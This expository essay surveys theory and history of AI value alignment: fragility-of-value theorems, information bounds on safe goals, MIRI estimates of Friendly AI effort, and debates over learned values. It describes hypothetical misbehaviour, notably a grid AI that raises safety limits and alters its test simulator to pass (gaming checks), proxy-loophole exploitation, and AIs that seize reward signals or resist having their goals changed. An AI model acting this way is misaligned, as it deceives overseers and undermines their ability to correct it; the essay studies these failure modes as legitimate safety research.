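*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that may include everything humans value. In its model, developers train an AI and check whether its value function, *g*, is close enough to the human one, *f*. If it is, they let the AI optimize the world. A forum summary, *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, compares this to training a model on human feedback and then deploying it with no further correction.

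The AI has an optimizing power, *k*. One way to model its effect is to start with a probability p(*x*) for each state *x* and shift probability towards the states that the AI values more:

Pₖ(*x*) ∝ p(*x*) × e^(k·g(*x*))

Cross and colleagues called *g* catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every method of optimizing, expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as *k* grows without limit. They then looked for catastrophic goals that could pass three kinds of test.

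The simplest version has a finite number of states, |X|, and both humans and the AI give each state a value from 0 to 1. The test allows *f* and *g* to disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans do not consider any state perfect, and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic goal can pass exactly when:

β ≥ 1/|X|

One state makes up 1/|X| of the total, so a single mistake is enough. The AI only has to give the worst state a value of 1. Cross and colleagues used the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains will crash if both of them turn:

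| What the trains do | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four states are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent. Under the formula above, it rises to 70 per cent when *k* is 10 and to more than 99 per cent when *k* is 50. A junction with 20 switches has about a million states, so a test that rules out every catastrophic goal could not allow an error in even one of them.

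The threshold is higher if humans consider some states perfect. Provided they assign at least three different values to states, a catastrophic goal has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 300 out of 1,000 states are perfect, the AI has to be wrong about at least 301. This offers limited reassurance because the definition of catastrophe is so strict. An AI that correctly rated one state as perfect, but gave a disaster the same rating, might choose either. Its goal would not count as catastrophic, since some ways of optimizing it would lead to the good state.

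Another version of the model replaces the list of states with a continuous space, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now ignores small disagreements. It requires only that the chance of finding *f* and *g* more than α apart, in a randomly sampled state, is less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic goal always passes, however small α and β are. To construct one, they took the human value function and added a thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI considers that state perfect. They could make the spike as thin as necessary to get past the test. (The full construction also trims the highest and lowest values slightly and adds a downward spike elsewhere.)

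Such a spike is easy to miss. If it covers a millionth of the space, a test of 100,000 random states will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The spike doesn't have to be very thin to be this small if the world can vary in many ways. In a space with ten dimensions, a region a quarter as wide as the whole space in every direction has about a millionth of the volume.

The theorem depends on allowing large errors in rare states. If the test instead guaranteed that *f* and *g* differ by at most α in every state, Armstrong's inequality would limit the loss to 2α. A good average score on sampled states doesn't limit the loss in this way, because a powerful AI doesn't choose states by sampling them.

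The last version comes closest to answering Neth. In this version, the test ensures that the AI wants more of every attribute that people want more of, but the AI may trade them off differently than people would. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI trained to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely, even though it would prefer more satisfaction if the number of meals stayed the same.

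The theorem concerns the frontier of possible states, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the attributes are bounded, an AI that passes the test can be sure to reduce human value to some level η or below exactly when at least one state on the frontier has a value of η or less. So the worst state on the frontier determines how much harm wrong trade-offs can do.

In the four-attribute example, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0). That state has a utility of 10 if values add up and 0 if they multiply. But an AI needs very distorted preferences to end up near it, as the following comparison of goals shows:

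| Weights in the AI's goal | True utility as a sum | True utility as a product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 20 | 625 |
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | 19.0 | 400 |
| (10, 10, 1, 1) | 15.5 | 24.5 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 |

Giving two of the attributes double their proper weight reduces the sum by 5 per cent and the product by 36 per cent, which is far from losing nearly everything. Leaving out the other two is much worse, at least if values multiply. This example therefore supports the claim about missing values much more strongly than the claim about small errors.

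The main limit of these results, as Cross and colleagues acknowledged, is that they prove catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They described the goal with the thin spike as "not particularly natural", and expected that after a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity. To calculate the probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. They suggested assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but the answer would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

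This limit matters for the cost of friendliness because, if harmful spikes are rare among trained systems, a developer might get an adequate goal with ordinary care, even though nobody could prove it safe. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a page from Dovetail, the research group behind the theorems, states the belief that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate goals that would actually end up in an AI would be catastrophic, and that another non-trivial fraction would turn out well. The theorems don't establish how large either fraction is.

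### How many bits a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) came closest to proving that complex values make a safe AI hard to build. It measures the difficulty as the amount of information a designer has to supply. Its theorems cover fixed "consequentialist" objectives, which depend only on the outcomes an AI brings about. They don't cover objectives that depend directly on the AI's actions, such as how well it imitates a person.

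One example from Marklund and colleagues is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns when a sensor reading gets too high, so the AI raises the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who noticed this could easily forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argued that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

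In their model the designer has a true reward function, r*, which is too complex to write out. The designer sends the AI a message of *k* bits, and the AI uses it to construct a proxy, r̂. Once the AI knows how its environment works, it does whatever leads to the highest expected r̂. The length of the message has a lower limit:

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the two reward functions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose r* is equally likely to be any of 1,024 functions. A proxy that exactly identifies r* contains 10 bits of information about it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One that always narrows the choice to two equally likely functions contains 9 bits.

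To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compared uninformed behaviour with uninformed goals. A humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function would do all it could to rearrange the world for something meaningless. The expected true reward is V₀ for the best uninformed behaviour and V̄ for the best uninformed goal. Marklund and colleagues assumed that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher, and they counted anything below a threshold V† between the two as catastrophic.

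Their main theorem gives the minimum information in a proxy that keeps expected performance at or above this threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The symbol σ̄ stands for the standard deviation of the true reward when the AI pursues the best uninformed goal. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

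The rarer safe outcomes are, the more the designer has to specify to pick one out. If a capable AI tried to bring about exactly one particular outcome, it would have some average probability of success across the environments it might face. *p* is the highest such average for any single possible outcome.

Dividing by *p* makes the bound much larger because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The designer is like someone giving a traveller a list of acceptable hotels without knowing which town they will visit. If each hotel has a one in a thousand chance of being in that town, the list needs about a thousand names. Likewise, the designer has to describe enough safe outcomes that the AI can probably achieve at least one.

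Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one half, the designer must supply at least 8 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues suggested much larger numbers for a coding AI. In their example, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test results, which might take terabytes to specify. The designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, so the total could reach billions of terabytes. This seems too high even within their model, because D in their formula depends on how much information it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a billion is safe, about 30 bits are enough to pick one, however long its full description is.

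A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one future is wonderful would tell us nothing about another that differs from it by a single atom, which is clearly not how human values work. Assuming independence also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a list of independent values has no pattern that would allow a short description.

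It also conflicts with the limits on how complex human values can be. A complete description of r* contains all the information about it, so the minimum the designer must send can't be greater than the length of that description. The inherited part of human values fits into 775 megabytes. Even if learning multiplied that by a thousand, the total would be under one terabyte, so the designer could never need billions of terabytes.

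Marklund and colleagues recognized that independence was a limitation and proved a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the highest chance of reaching any outcome in a particular group.

They argued that this would not help much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally achievable. If the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, reaching any one of them is no easier than reaching a particular one. But some groups that matter to people are very broad, such as all the futures in which everyone is alive and free in a hundred years. A capable AI could very probably bring about one of these futures, even though any particular one may be almost impossible to bring about. If *p* were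 0.9 for such a group, and D were still 4 bits, the minimum would fall to about 4.4 bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on how broadly the AI can generalize from what the designer tells it. Marklund and colleagues left a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

Even a high bound applies only to the amount of information, not to the research or time required. The message could consist of records of people's choices, which may be easy to collect in large amounts.

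The final theorem concerns AIs with limited capability. Marklund and colleagues called it "Goldilocks' Law" because it calls for just the right amount of optimization. The AI maximizes its expected proxy reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. A number λ sets how strongly it optimizes. The probability of each policy π is then proportional to its starting probability, Q(π), times an exponential factor, where f̂(π) is its expected proxy reward:

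P(π) ∝ Q(π) × e^(λ·f̂(π))

Suppose an AI can choose among 500,000 useful policies, 500,000 useless ones and a single loophole, each equally likely at first. The useful policies have a value of 1 for both true value and proxy reward, the useless ones have 0 for both, and the loophole has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 2.

| Optimization pressure (λ) | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
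| 5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.001 |

The proxy works very well until the AI optimizes strongly enough to find the loophole reliably. Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a trained language model close to its original version or by stopping training early. (Cross and colleagues recommended quantilizers, which are also designed to optimize less intensely.)

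Marklund and colleagues proved that if the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy with no more than that amount, and a λ above zero, for which the AI does better on average than V₀. A designer who can't supply enough information for a safe superintelligence could therefore still build a weaker AI that is useful. But the improvement is guaranteed only for a suitable proxy, and it may be tiny. Limiting the AI also means giving up whatever a more capable one with a better goal could have achieved.

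## How much extra work friendliness was expected to take, 2001 to 2013

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected friendliness to add little to the programmers' workload, but by 2013 MIRI was calling the extra difficulty large. These Institute forecasts were about work, and a project can't calculate how many people or how much time it will need from a minimum number of bits.

### The 2001 estimate

The earliest and most exact forecast is in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, even in an all-out race to superintelligence. If the rest took 1,000 programmer-years, friendliness would take at most 100. Assuming the work divides evenly, a team of 50 would finish in at most 22 years instead of 20, and five more programmers would bring that back to 20.

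He concluded that a careless project would have no huge advantage. The speed it gained by skipping friendliness would probably be insignificant compared with differences in funding or in the researchers' intelligence. In the same example, a careless team of 40 would need 25 years and lose to the careful team of 50.

Yudkowsky presented the ratio as a prediction of his own theory, and he had no record of similar projects to check it against. He reasoned that a general intelligence needs so many other things that friendliness would be a small part of the total work. He also assumed that there would be enough computing power for AI, but not so much that brute force could replace most of the other programming.

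The ten-to-one ratio covers only programmer-hours, so it doesn't limit how much research has to come before the programming. Yudkowsky distinguished research from programming, and allowed that friendliness might take great depth of understanding, even compared with creating AI.

A few pages earlier, though, he had judged that with the computers of 2001, building an AI would take more genius than making it friendly. He hoped this would still be true when AI first became barely possible. In that case, any team able to build an AI would also be clever enough to make it friendly. He made a similar argument against regulation, saying that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle friendliness well. But he also listed a separate requirement, the intelligence to *accept* that friendliness is necessary, which a brilliant team could lack.

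The ratio also leaves out time spent deliberately slowing the AI's self-improvement, which Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent". This delay adds time to the project even if it takes hardly any programming. He wanted it to be short compared with the ordinary differences in speed between projects, so that it would not give a careless rival a significant advantage.

### A higher standard

Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky raised his standard for going ahead with an AI project. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realizing in late 2002 that the AI proposals he had made in 1997 would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for continuing at full speed without complete knowledge. He now thought that the only rule that could have saved him was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He also thought that even the best available project could still kill everyone.

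A project that only has to be safer than its rivals can stop working on friendliness once it is ahead, but one that has to know its design is safe must continue until it knows, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. The 2001 figure covered the programming that friendliness would require. The new standard added research that had to be finished before the programming could start.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems and ranked them by theoretical difficulty. The easiest was keeping a well-specified goal unchanged while the AI rewrites itself, which he called "relatively straightforward". Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a framework for the goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity was the hardest.

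To illustrate the hardest problem, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose makers press a reward button when it pleases them. The AI covers the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. Another AI learns to make people smile and produces tiny smiley faces everywhere. In both cases, as with the diamond maximizer, the goal fails to refer to what the makers had in mind. The length of a full description of human values has more to do with the problem of choosing something nice, which Yudkowsky ranked only in the middle for difficulty.

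Yudkowsky compared all this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". A project could do that by trying AI designs until it found a few things that worked, without necessarily understanding why, and combining them into a self-improving system. He feared that somebody would throw together such a system before a careful project had solved the problems of AI, solved those of Friendly AI and taught the AI what it needed to know.

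The 2004 comparison widened the gap between the two projects. The 2001 estimate compared the work on friendliness with the work on the rest of one AI, as if a careless project would do the rest in much the same way. In the 2004 comparison, the careless project also saves effort on the AI itself, because its developers don't have to understand their own methods.

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that Friendly AI could not be invented at the last moment and added to a finished design. Neural networks were opaque, and programs that evolve by trial and error do not exactly preserve their makers' original goal. In what he called the nightmare scenario, the field develops powerful, mature techniques that are useless for Friendly AI, and a careful project has to redo three decades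 of work from scratch. He compared this with the Y2K problem, which was very expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not foreseen what later ones would need.

Thirty years of a whole field's work would be far more than a tenth of one project's budget. But the chapter presents the nightmare as a warning about what might happen, and doesn't estimate how likely it was or how much of the old work a careful project could reuse.

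In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a modest difference in funding could outweigh all the extra work friendliness required. In the 2006 chapter, he strongly doubted that money and extra staff could solve the problem. If a foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, without any real interest in the subject. He cited a rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of effort, and gave the example of Mozart, who began composing symphonies at four and needed another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. People hoping to make progress on Friendly AI would therefore have to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them.

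AI researchers need long training too, so the rule that expertise takes about ten years does not by itself show that friendliness takes extra work. Yudkowsky's better point was that the relevant knowledge was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and other subjects, and no course of study had trained people to combine it. A careful project would therefore have to help create a new profession, instead of hiring from an existing one as a careless project could.

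The highest estimate came from outside the Institute. In a comment beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI. A project that solved friendliness before starting to build the AI would then take more than twice as long as rivals that skipped friendliness. The table compares this with Yudkowsky's figures from 2001 and 2017, assuming that teams are the same size and that time is proportional to programmer-hours.

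| Time a careless project takes | Extra time, Yudkowsky in 2001 | Extra time, Legg in 2008 | Extra time, Yudkowsky in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | under 3 months | over 2 years | at least 1 year |
| 10 years | at most 1 year | over 10 years | at least 2 years |
| 20 years | at most 2 years | over 20 years | at least 2 years |

The guesses differ partly because they cover different work. Yudkowsky's first figure leaves out research, whereas Legg was thinking of an extremely robust solution, fully worked out before anyone builds the AI. Legg gave no calculation either.

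The next two papers did little to narrow the range. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* answered people who, on first hearing of the problem, propose a simple design and think it is enough. If the simple designs fail, friendliness takes extra work, but the amount could be a month or a century. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Institute recommended that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability. Their advice assumes that people can advance one without advancing the other equally, but it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the extra work.

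### The lemma of 2013

In 2013 MIRI turned the claim that Friendly AI would take extra work into a lemma, "Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", which it thought followed from its five theses. MIRI gave two reasons for the difficulty. The first is that getting the goal system right takes a lot of work and cleverness. The second, "probably more importantly", is that the rest of the AI has to be clean enough for its goals to survive a billion successive self-modifications.

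Complexity of value bears only on the first reason, the difficulty of getting the goal right. An AI meant to keep making paperclips through a billion rewrites would need the same clean design as a Friendly AI. So if MIRI's ranking was right, the first reason accounted for less than half of the extra difficulty, and complexity for only part of that, since even a simple goal about the world is hard to specify.

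The ranking also reversed the one from 2004, when Yudkowsky thought keeping a goal stable was the easiest of his three problems in theory. A change that large suggests neither ranking deserves much confidence.

MIRI did not explain the word "bounded" or put a number on the bound, but the lemma gives two reasons to expect a limit. Friendly AI is possible, because almost any goal can be combined with great intelligence. And an AI smart enough to modify itself without changing its goal will tend to preserve that goal, whatever it is. The extra demand comes from the possibility that an intelligence explosion starts earlier, with a cruder AI that rewrites itself by methods that don't preserve its goals.

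MIRI compared Friendly AI with the least capable AI that could start an intelligence explosion, so the lemma differs slightly from the conclusion that a Friendly AI takes more work than the easiest AI to build *of equal capability*. A Friendly AI might have to be smarter about self-modification than MIRI's baseline AI, in which case some of the extra work would go into making it more capable. The comparison also depends on there being an intelligence explosion. If AIs improved slowly and people checked each new version, developers would have more chances to repair an AI that was careless about its own goals.

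### From information to effort

A long specification adds to the work of building an AI only if someone has to produce and check it. All of that work is extra only if none of it also helps the developers make the AI more capable.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that a Friendly AI needs extensive information about human values. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, which Yudkowsky imagined as a utility function with at least 245 components. Programmers who gave an AI ten commandments would at best transfer rough versions of ten components. The AI would ignore the rest, and might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty.

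However, Yudkowsky thought an AI with general intelligence would have to work out what people want, rather than programmers writing out all 245. Anyone who tried to do this with an ordinary computer program would, he thought, be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He also left some attractive rules out of the starting design, such as a requirement that people be able to understand how their world works, because the rules were complex, which would make the design harder to implement, and were guesses, which would add to the chance of error. Here he did argue directly that more information means more work, but as a reason for programmers to write less.

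Indirect normativity, which MIRI recommended in 2013, also makes the programmers' work depend less on how much information human values contain. The AI would have a method for finding out those values, so they could be twice as complex without doubling the work, provided the method still worked.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that the method itself would take real work. An AI consists of its code and doesn't receive it as a document to check and hand back if it is wrong. Its makers therefore can't rely on its intelligence to make it notice when its instructions are not what they meant, though people tend to assume it will. Someone would have to write the "Do What I Mean" instruction that programmers joke about, which Yudkowsky considered a major technical challenge. This is a good reason to expect some extra work, but it doesn't show how much.

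Yudkowsky's chapter tells a well-known story about the US Army, though he warned that it might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on half of a set of 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and half of a set of 100 photographs of trees without tanks. The network classified the remaining photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new ones. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

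The researchers' test took little effort, but it missed the fault because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training ones. Taking pictures in different weather would have been more work but would have revealed the problem. For an AI that will later become much more powerful, an equivalent test may be impossible, since no one can safely observe how it behaves with powers it doesn't yet have. Its makers would need some kind of proof or deep understanding instead. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* thought the assurance would have to cover the hardware too. If a number grew too large for the computer to store, an AI that valued cheesecake at 0.001 might end up valuing it at 10^50.

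These are strong reasons to expect checking to take a lot of work, but they apply to short goals as well as long ones. The goal in the photograph example was just to recognize tanks, and a numerical fault could corrupt a one-line utility function. A longer specification has more places for mistakes, so complexity adds to the work of checking, but it is not the main cause of that work.

The Institute mostly assumed that work on friendliness does nothing for capability. The 2004 list of ways to wipe out humanity supports the weaker claim that a project can build a powerful AI without doing that work. The work might still help with capability, just as a drug company can sell a medicine without knowing why it works, but may develop a better one if it finds out.

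Some of the Institute's own statements are also difficult to reconcile with the idea that friendliness is separate, additional work. Yudkowsky writes in *Ghosts in the Machine* that the conscience the programmers build is the AI itself, not an extra module that restrains a selfish AI. If so, it is hard to separate the hours they spent on friendliness from the hours they spent making the AI able to decide anything at all.

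None of the works from 2001 to 2013 includes a measurement of the extra work friendliness would take. Nobody had built a powerful general AI, friendly or not, so there were no projects to compare.

### Starting early and getting a lead

MIRI drew two practical conclusions from the extra difficulty. First, work on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement should begin as soon as possible, because basic research often takes a long time. Second, a careful project would need some advantage over less careful ones, and MIRI was unwilling to leave that advantage to chance. It thought that bringing together the smartest researchers might matter more than having giant supercomputers.

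MIRI worried less about who would build a self-improving AI than about the fact that no one knew how to give one known, stable preferences, so it put research ahead of trying to stop bad actors. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said civilization didn't seem to be handling friendliness on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, find the money to pay them, and hold research workshops. His own next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible.

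An early start helps only with work that doesn't depend on the details of the eventual AI. Suppose friendliness takes ten years of research. A careful project that can do all of it before the race begins loses no time, but if half has to wait for a working design, the project finishes five years behind an equally able rival. Legg predicted that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. Another commenter answered that finishing sooner is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. This is a good reason not to launch an unsafe AI, but it doesn't help the careful project finish first.

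The careful project might not have to finish first if others used its results. One commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky solved friendliness at about the time someone else built a general AI, the two might be able to combine their work. *Creating Friendly AI* had already considered a world in which funding mattered much more than the researchers' intelligence. Yudkowsky thought safety in that world would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of friendliness.

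*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's strategy, expected a project with no friendliness requirement to beat one that insisted on a provably friendly design. It recommended that the Institute prepare for this and offer other researchers theoretical insights for their own safety mechanisms. It also warned that even a provably friendly design would suffer from compromises and errors in implementation. The careful project would therefore need ordinary safety measures as well as the proof.

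## Whether values must be written in or can be learned

The amount of extra work depends on what the builders of a Friendly AI have to supply. Under the argument, they had to make the AI look for the right thing and care about what it found. The Institute's designs from 2001 onwards had the AI learn most of what people value, although the argument is commonly misread as requiring builders to type in every human value. Yudkowsky stressed in his later note on the burning building that the argument also did not assume a powerful AI would be too stupid to understand people.

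### Goals as guesses

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop its programmers from changing them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a design he called external reference semantics, in which the AI would treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, named "Friendliness". The AI's current description of Friendliness would be only an approximation. The programmers know more about Friendliness than a young AI does, so the AI would treat what they say as evidence about it.

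In his example, the AI thinks an action X is 90 per cent likely to be friendly. It expects the programmers to speak up about bad actions more reliably than about good ones. Out of 100,000 possible cases, it expects the following:

| What the programmers say | X is friendly | X is unfriendly | Resulting chance that X is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
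| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single remark from the programmers makes the AI nearly certain, even if it began with a strong belief to the contrary. The AI also has a reason to keep the programmers able to make remarks. If it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly after asking them and a 50 per cent chance otherwise, cutting itself off from them would make it worse at achieving friendliness, whatever that turns out to be.

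Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. If a certain signal always changes the goals, the AI may in effect be pursuing the signal. He illustrated this with an imaginary programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI offers to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. Once patched to care whether the programmer is satisfied with its goals, it offers to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize satisfaction.

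His remedy was to have the AI look behind the programmers' words to what caused them. If the programmers feel that something is wrong but can't say why, the AI should record an "anchor" and look for the missing reason. If they make a mistake in turning their intentions into code, the AI should treat it like a stray "q" in the word "friendly" and restore what they were trying to write. *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a 2002 mailing-list post, sums up the idea as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

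This design could correct many errors, but the AI has to start with roughly the right idea of whose words count as evidence, and what they are evidence of. The programmers themselves tell it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity and noted that it limits trust. If the AI has its own reasons to assign a 0.2 per cent chance that the programmers overstate everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent.

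Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pointed out in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the full definition of friendliness required the AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, which only a superintelligence could do. Until the AI reached that level, its values were left to "programmers", and Hibbard expected their wealthy employers to choose values that suited themselves.

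### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gave the AI something more definite to look for. In it, Yudkowsky imagined that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The AI should work out, or extrapolate, what people would want under better conditions:

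- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI should not count the murder as part of his volition.
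- *If we had grown up farther together.* The AI should predict how people would influence one another, and not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where these predictions converge and people's wishes mostly agree. People's idealized wishes would also determine which of their desires to count and how to interpret the result.

Yudkowsky named three things that make a prediction of a person's volition less trustworthy. "Spread" means that the volition is unpredictable. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now.

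The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, a prediction that our distant future selves will probably adore cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

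The definition is one sentence of English, yet the values it leads to could be at least as complicated as Frankena's list, which makes it a good example of indirect specification. But somebody still has to turn phrases like "the people we wished we were" into a procedure. Yudkowsky called his three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

### The length of a pointer

Complexity of value concerns K(V), the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, V. An AI that has already learned a great deal about the world, W, needs only K(V | W). This is the conditional complexity of V, or the length of the shortest program that computes V when it can consult W. The two are related by

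K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V | W) + a small term

So K(V | W) can be tiny even when V is enormous. Suppose W contains about a million separate concepts (2²⁰), one of which is an accurate account of what people value. A 20-bit index is then enough to pick it out, even if the account is as large as the 775-megabyte limit for the genome.

The strongest reply to the idea that complex values must make a safe AI take much more work to build is that the AI can learn those values. It has to learn about the world anyway, including what people value, so its builders only have to add something that directs it to use that knowledge as its goal.

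A short pointer can still be hard to find, because the AI's concepts are not labelled. The builders need to know which concept is the right one, and the AI may have no separate concept that quite matches. Arbital suggested that a rule for working out human values from evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves, but added that by 2017 every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

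A pointer to the wrong goal can also be short. Suppose it takes 40 bits to point to what people value and 30 bits to point to what people approve of when asked. A learner that weighs goals the way AIXI weighs hypotheses will favour approval by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a better model of the world shortens both pointers by 15 bits, that factor stays the same. Training on examples in which people approve of something bad for them could reverse this, but the trainers would have to recognize those examples, and they may approve of the same things.

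### Smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then use what they learned as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines, which would learn from human happiness as a reward and human unhappiness as a punishment.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. He said the machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard began his reply by saying that intelligence is essentially a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

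Yudkowsky's 2006 draft on global risk replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces that fill the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because the AI is clever enough to take over a galaxy but can't tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, without demonstrating a general problem.

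Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that an AI may be able to tell two things apart and still put them in the same category. For example, suppose objects differ in four yes-or-no features, which gives 16 kinds of object and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels 11 of the kinds, the other five could each go either way, so 2⁵, or 32, of those sortings fit the labels. The AI's choice among the 32 depends on how it generalizes, and it could choose wrongly without misperceiving anything.

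People reject the molecular smiley face partly because they don't want a galaxy full of such faces. Yudkowsky argued that an AI can't learn such a judgement from training photographs if none of them requires it. Similarly, an AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not learn whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. The question did not arise then, so it could not have affected the labels on the pictures.

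Hibbard was right that a better learner would make fewer crude mistakes, and image recognition has since improved enormously. But another of Yudkowsky's examples doesn't depend on a mistake about faces. An AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could still fix everyone's face in a permanent smile. Smiles are usually evidence of happiness, but getting better at recognizing them does not make an AI pursue happiness.

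Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, agreed that nobody could write down an accurate summary of human values. Hibbard compared the task to language processing, where linguists had spent generations writing rules that worked poorly on computers, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. He thought any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value.

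Muehlhauser accepted this but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and maximize them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also thought people were too confused about the instruction to make it precise. For example, it isn't clear whether "humans" includes uploaded minds, or whether "values" means signals in the brain's reward system or some idealized version of them.

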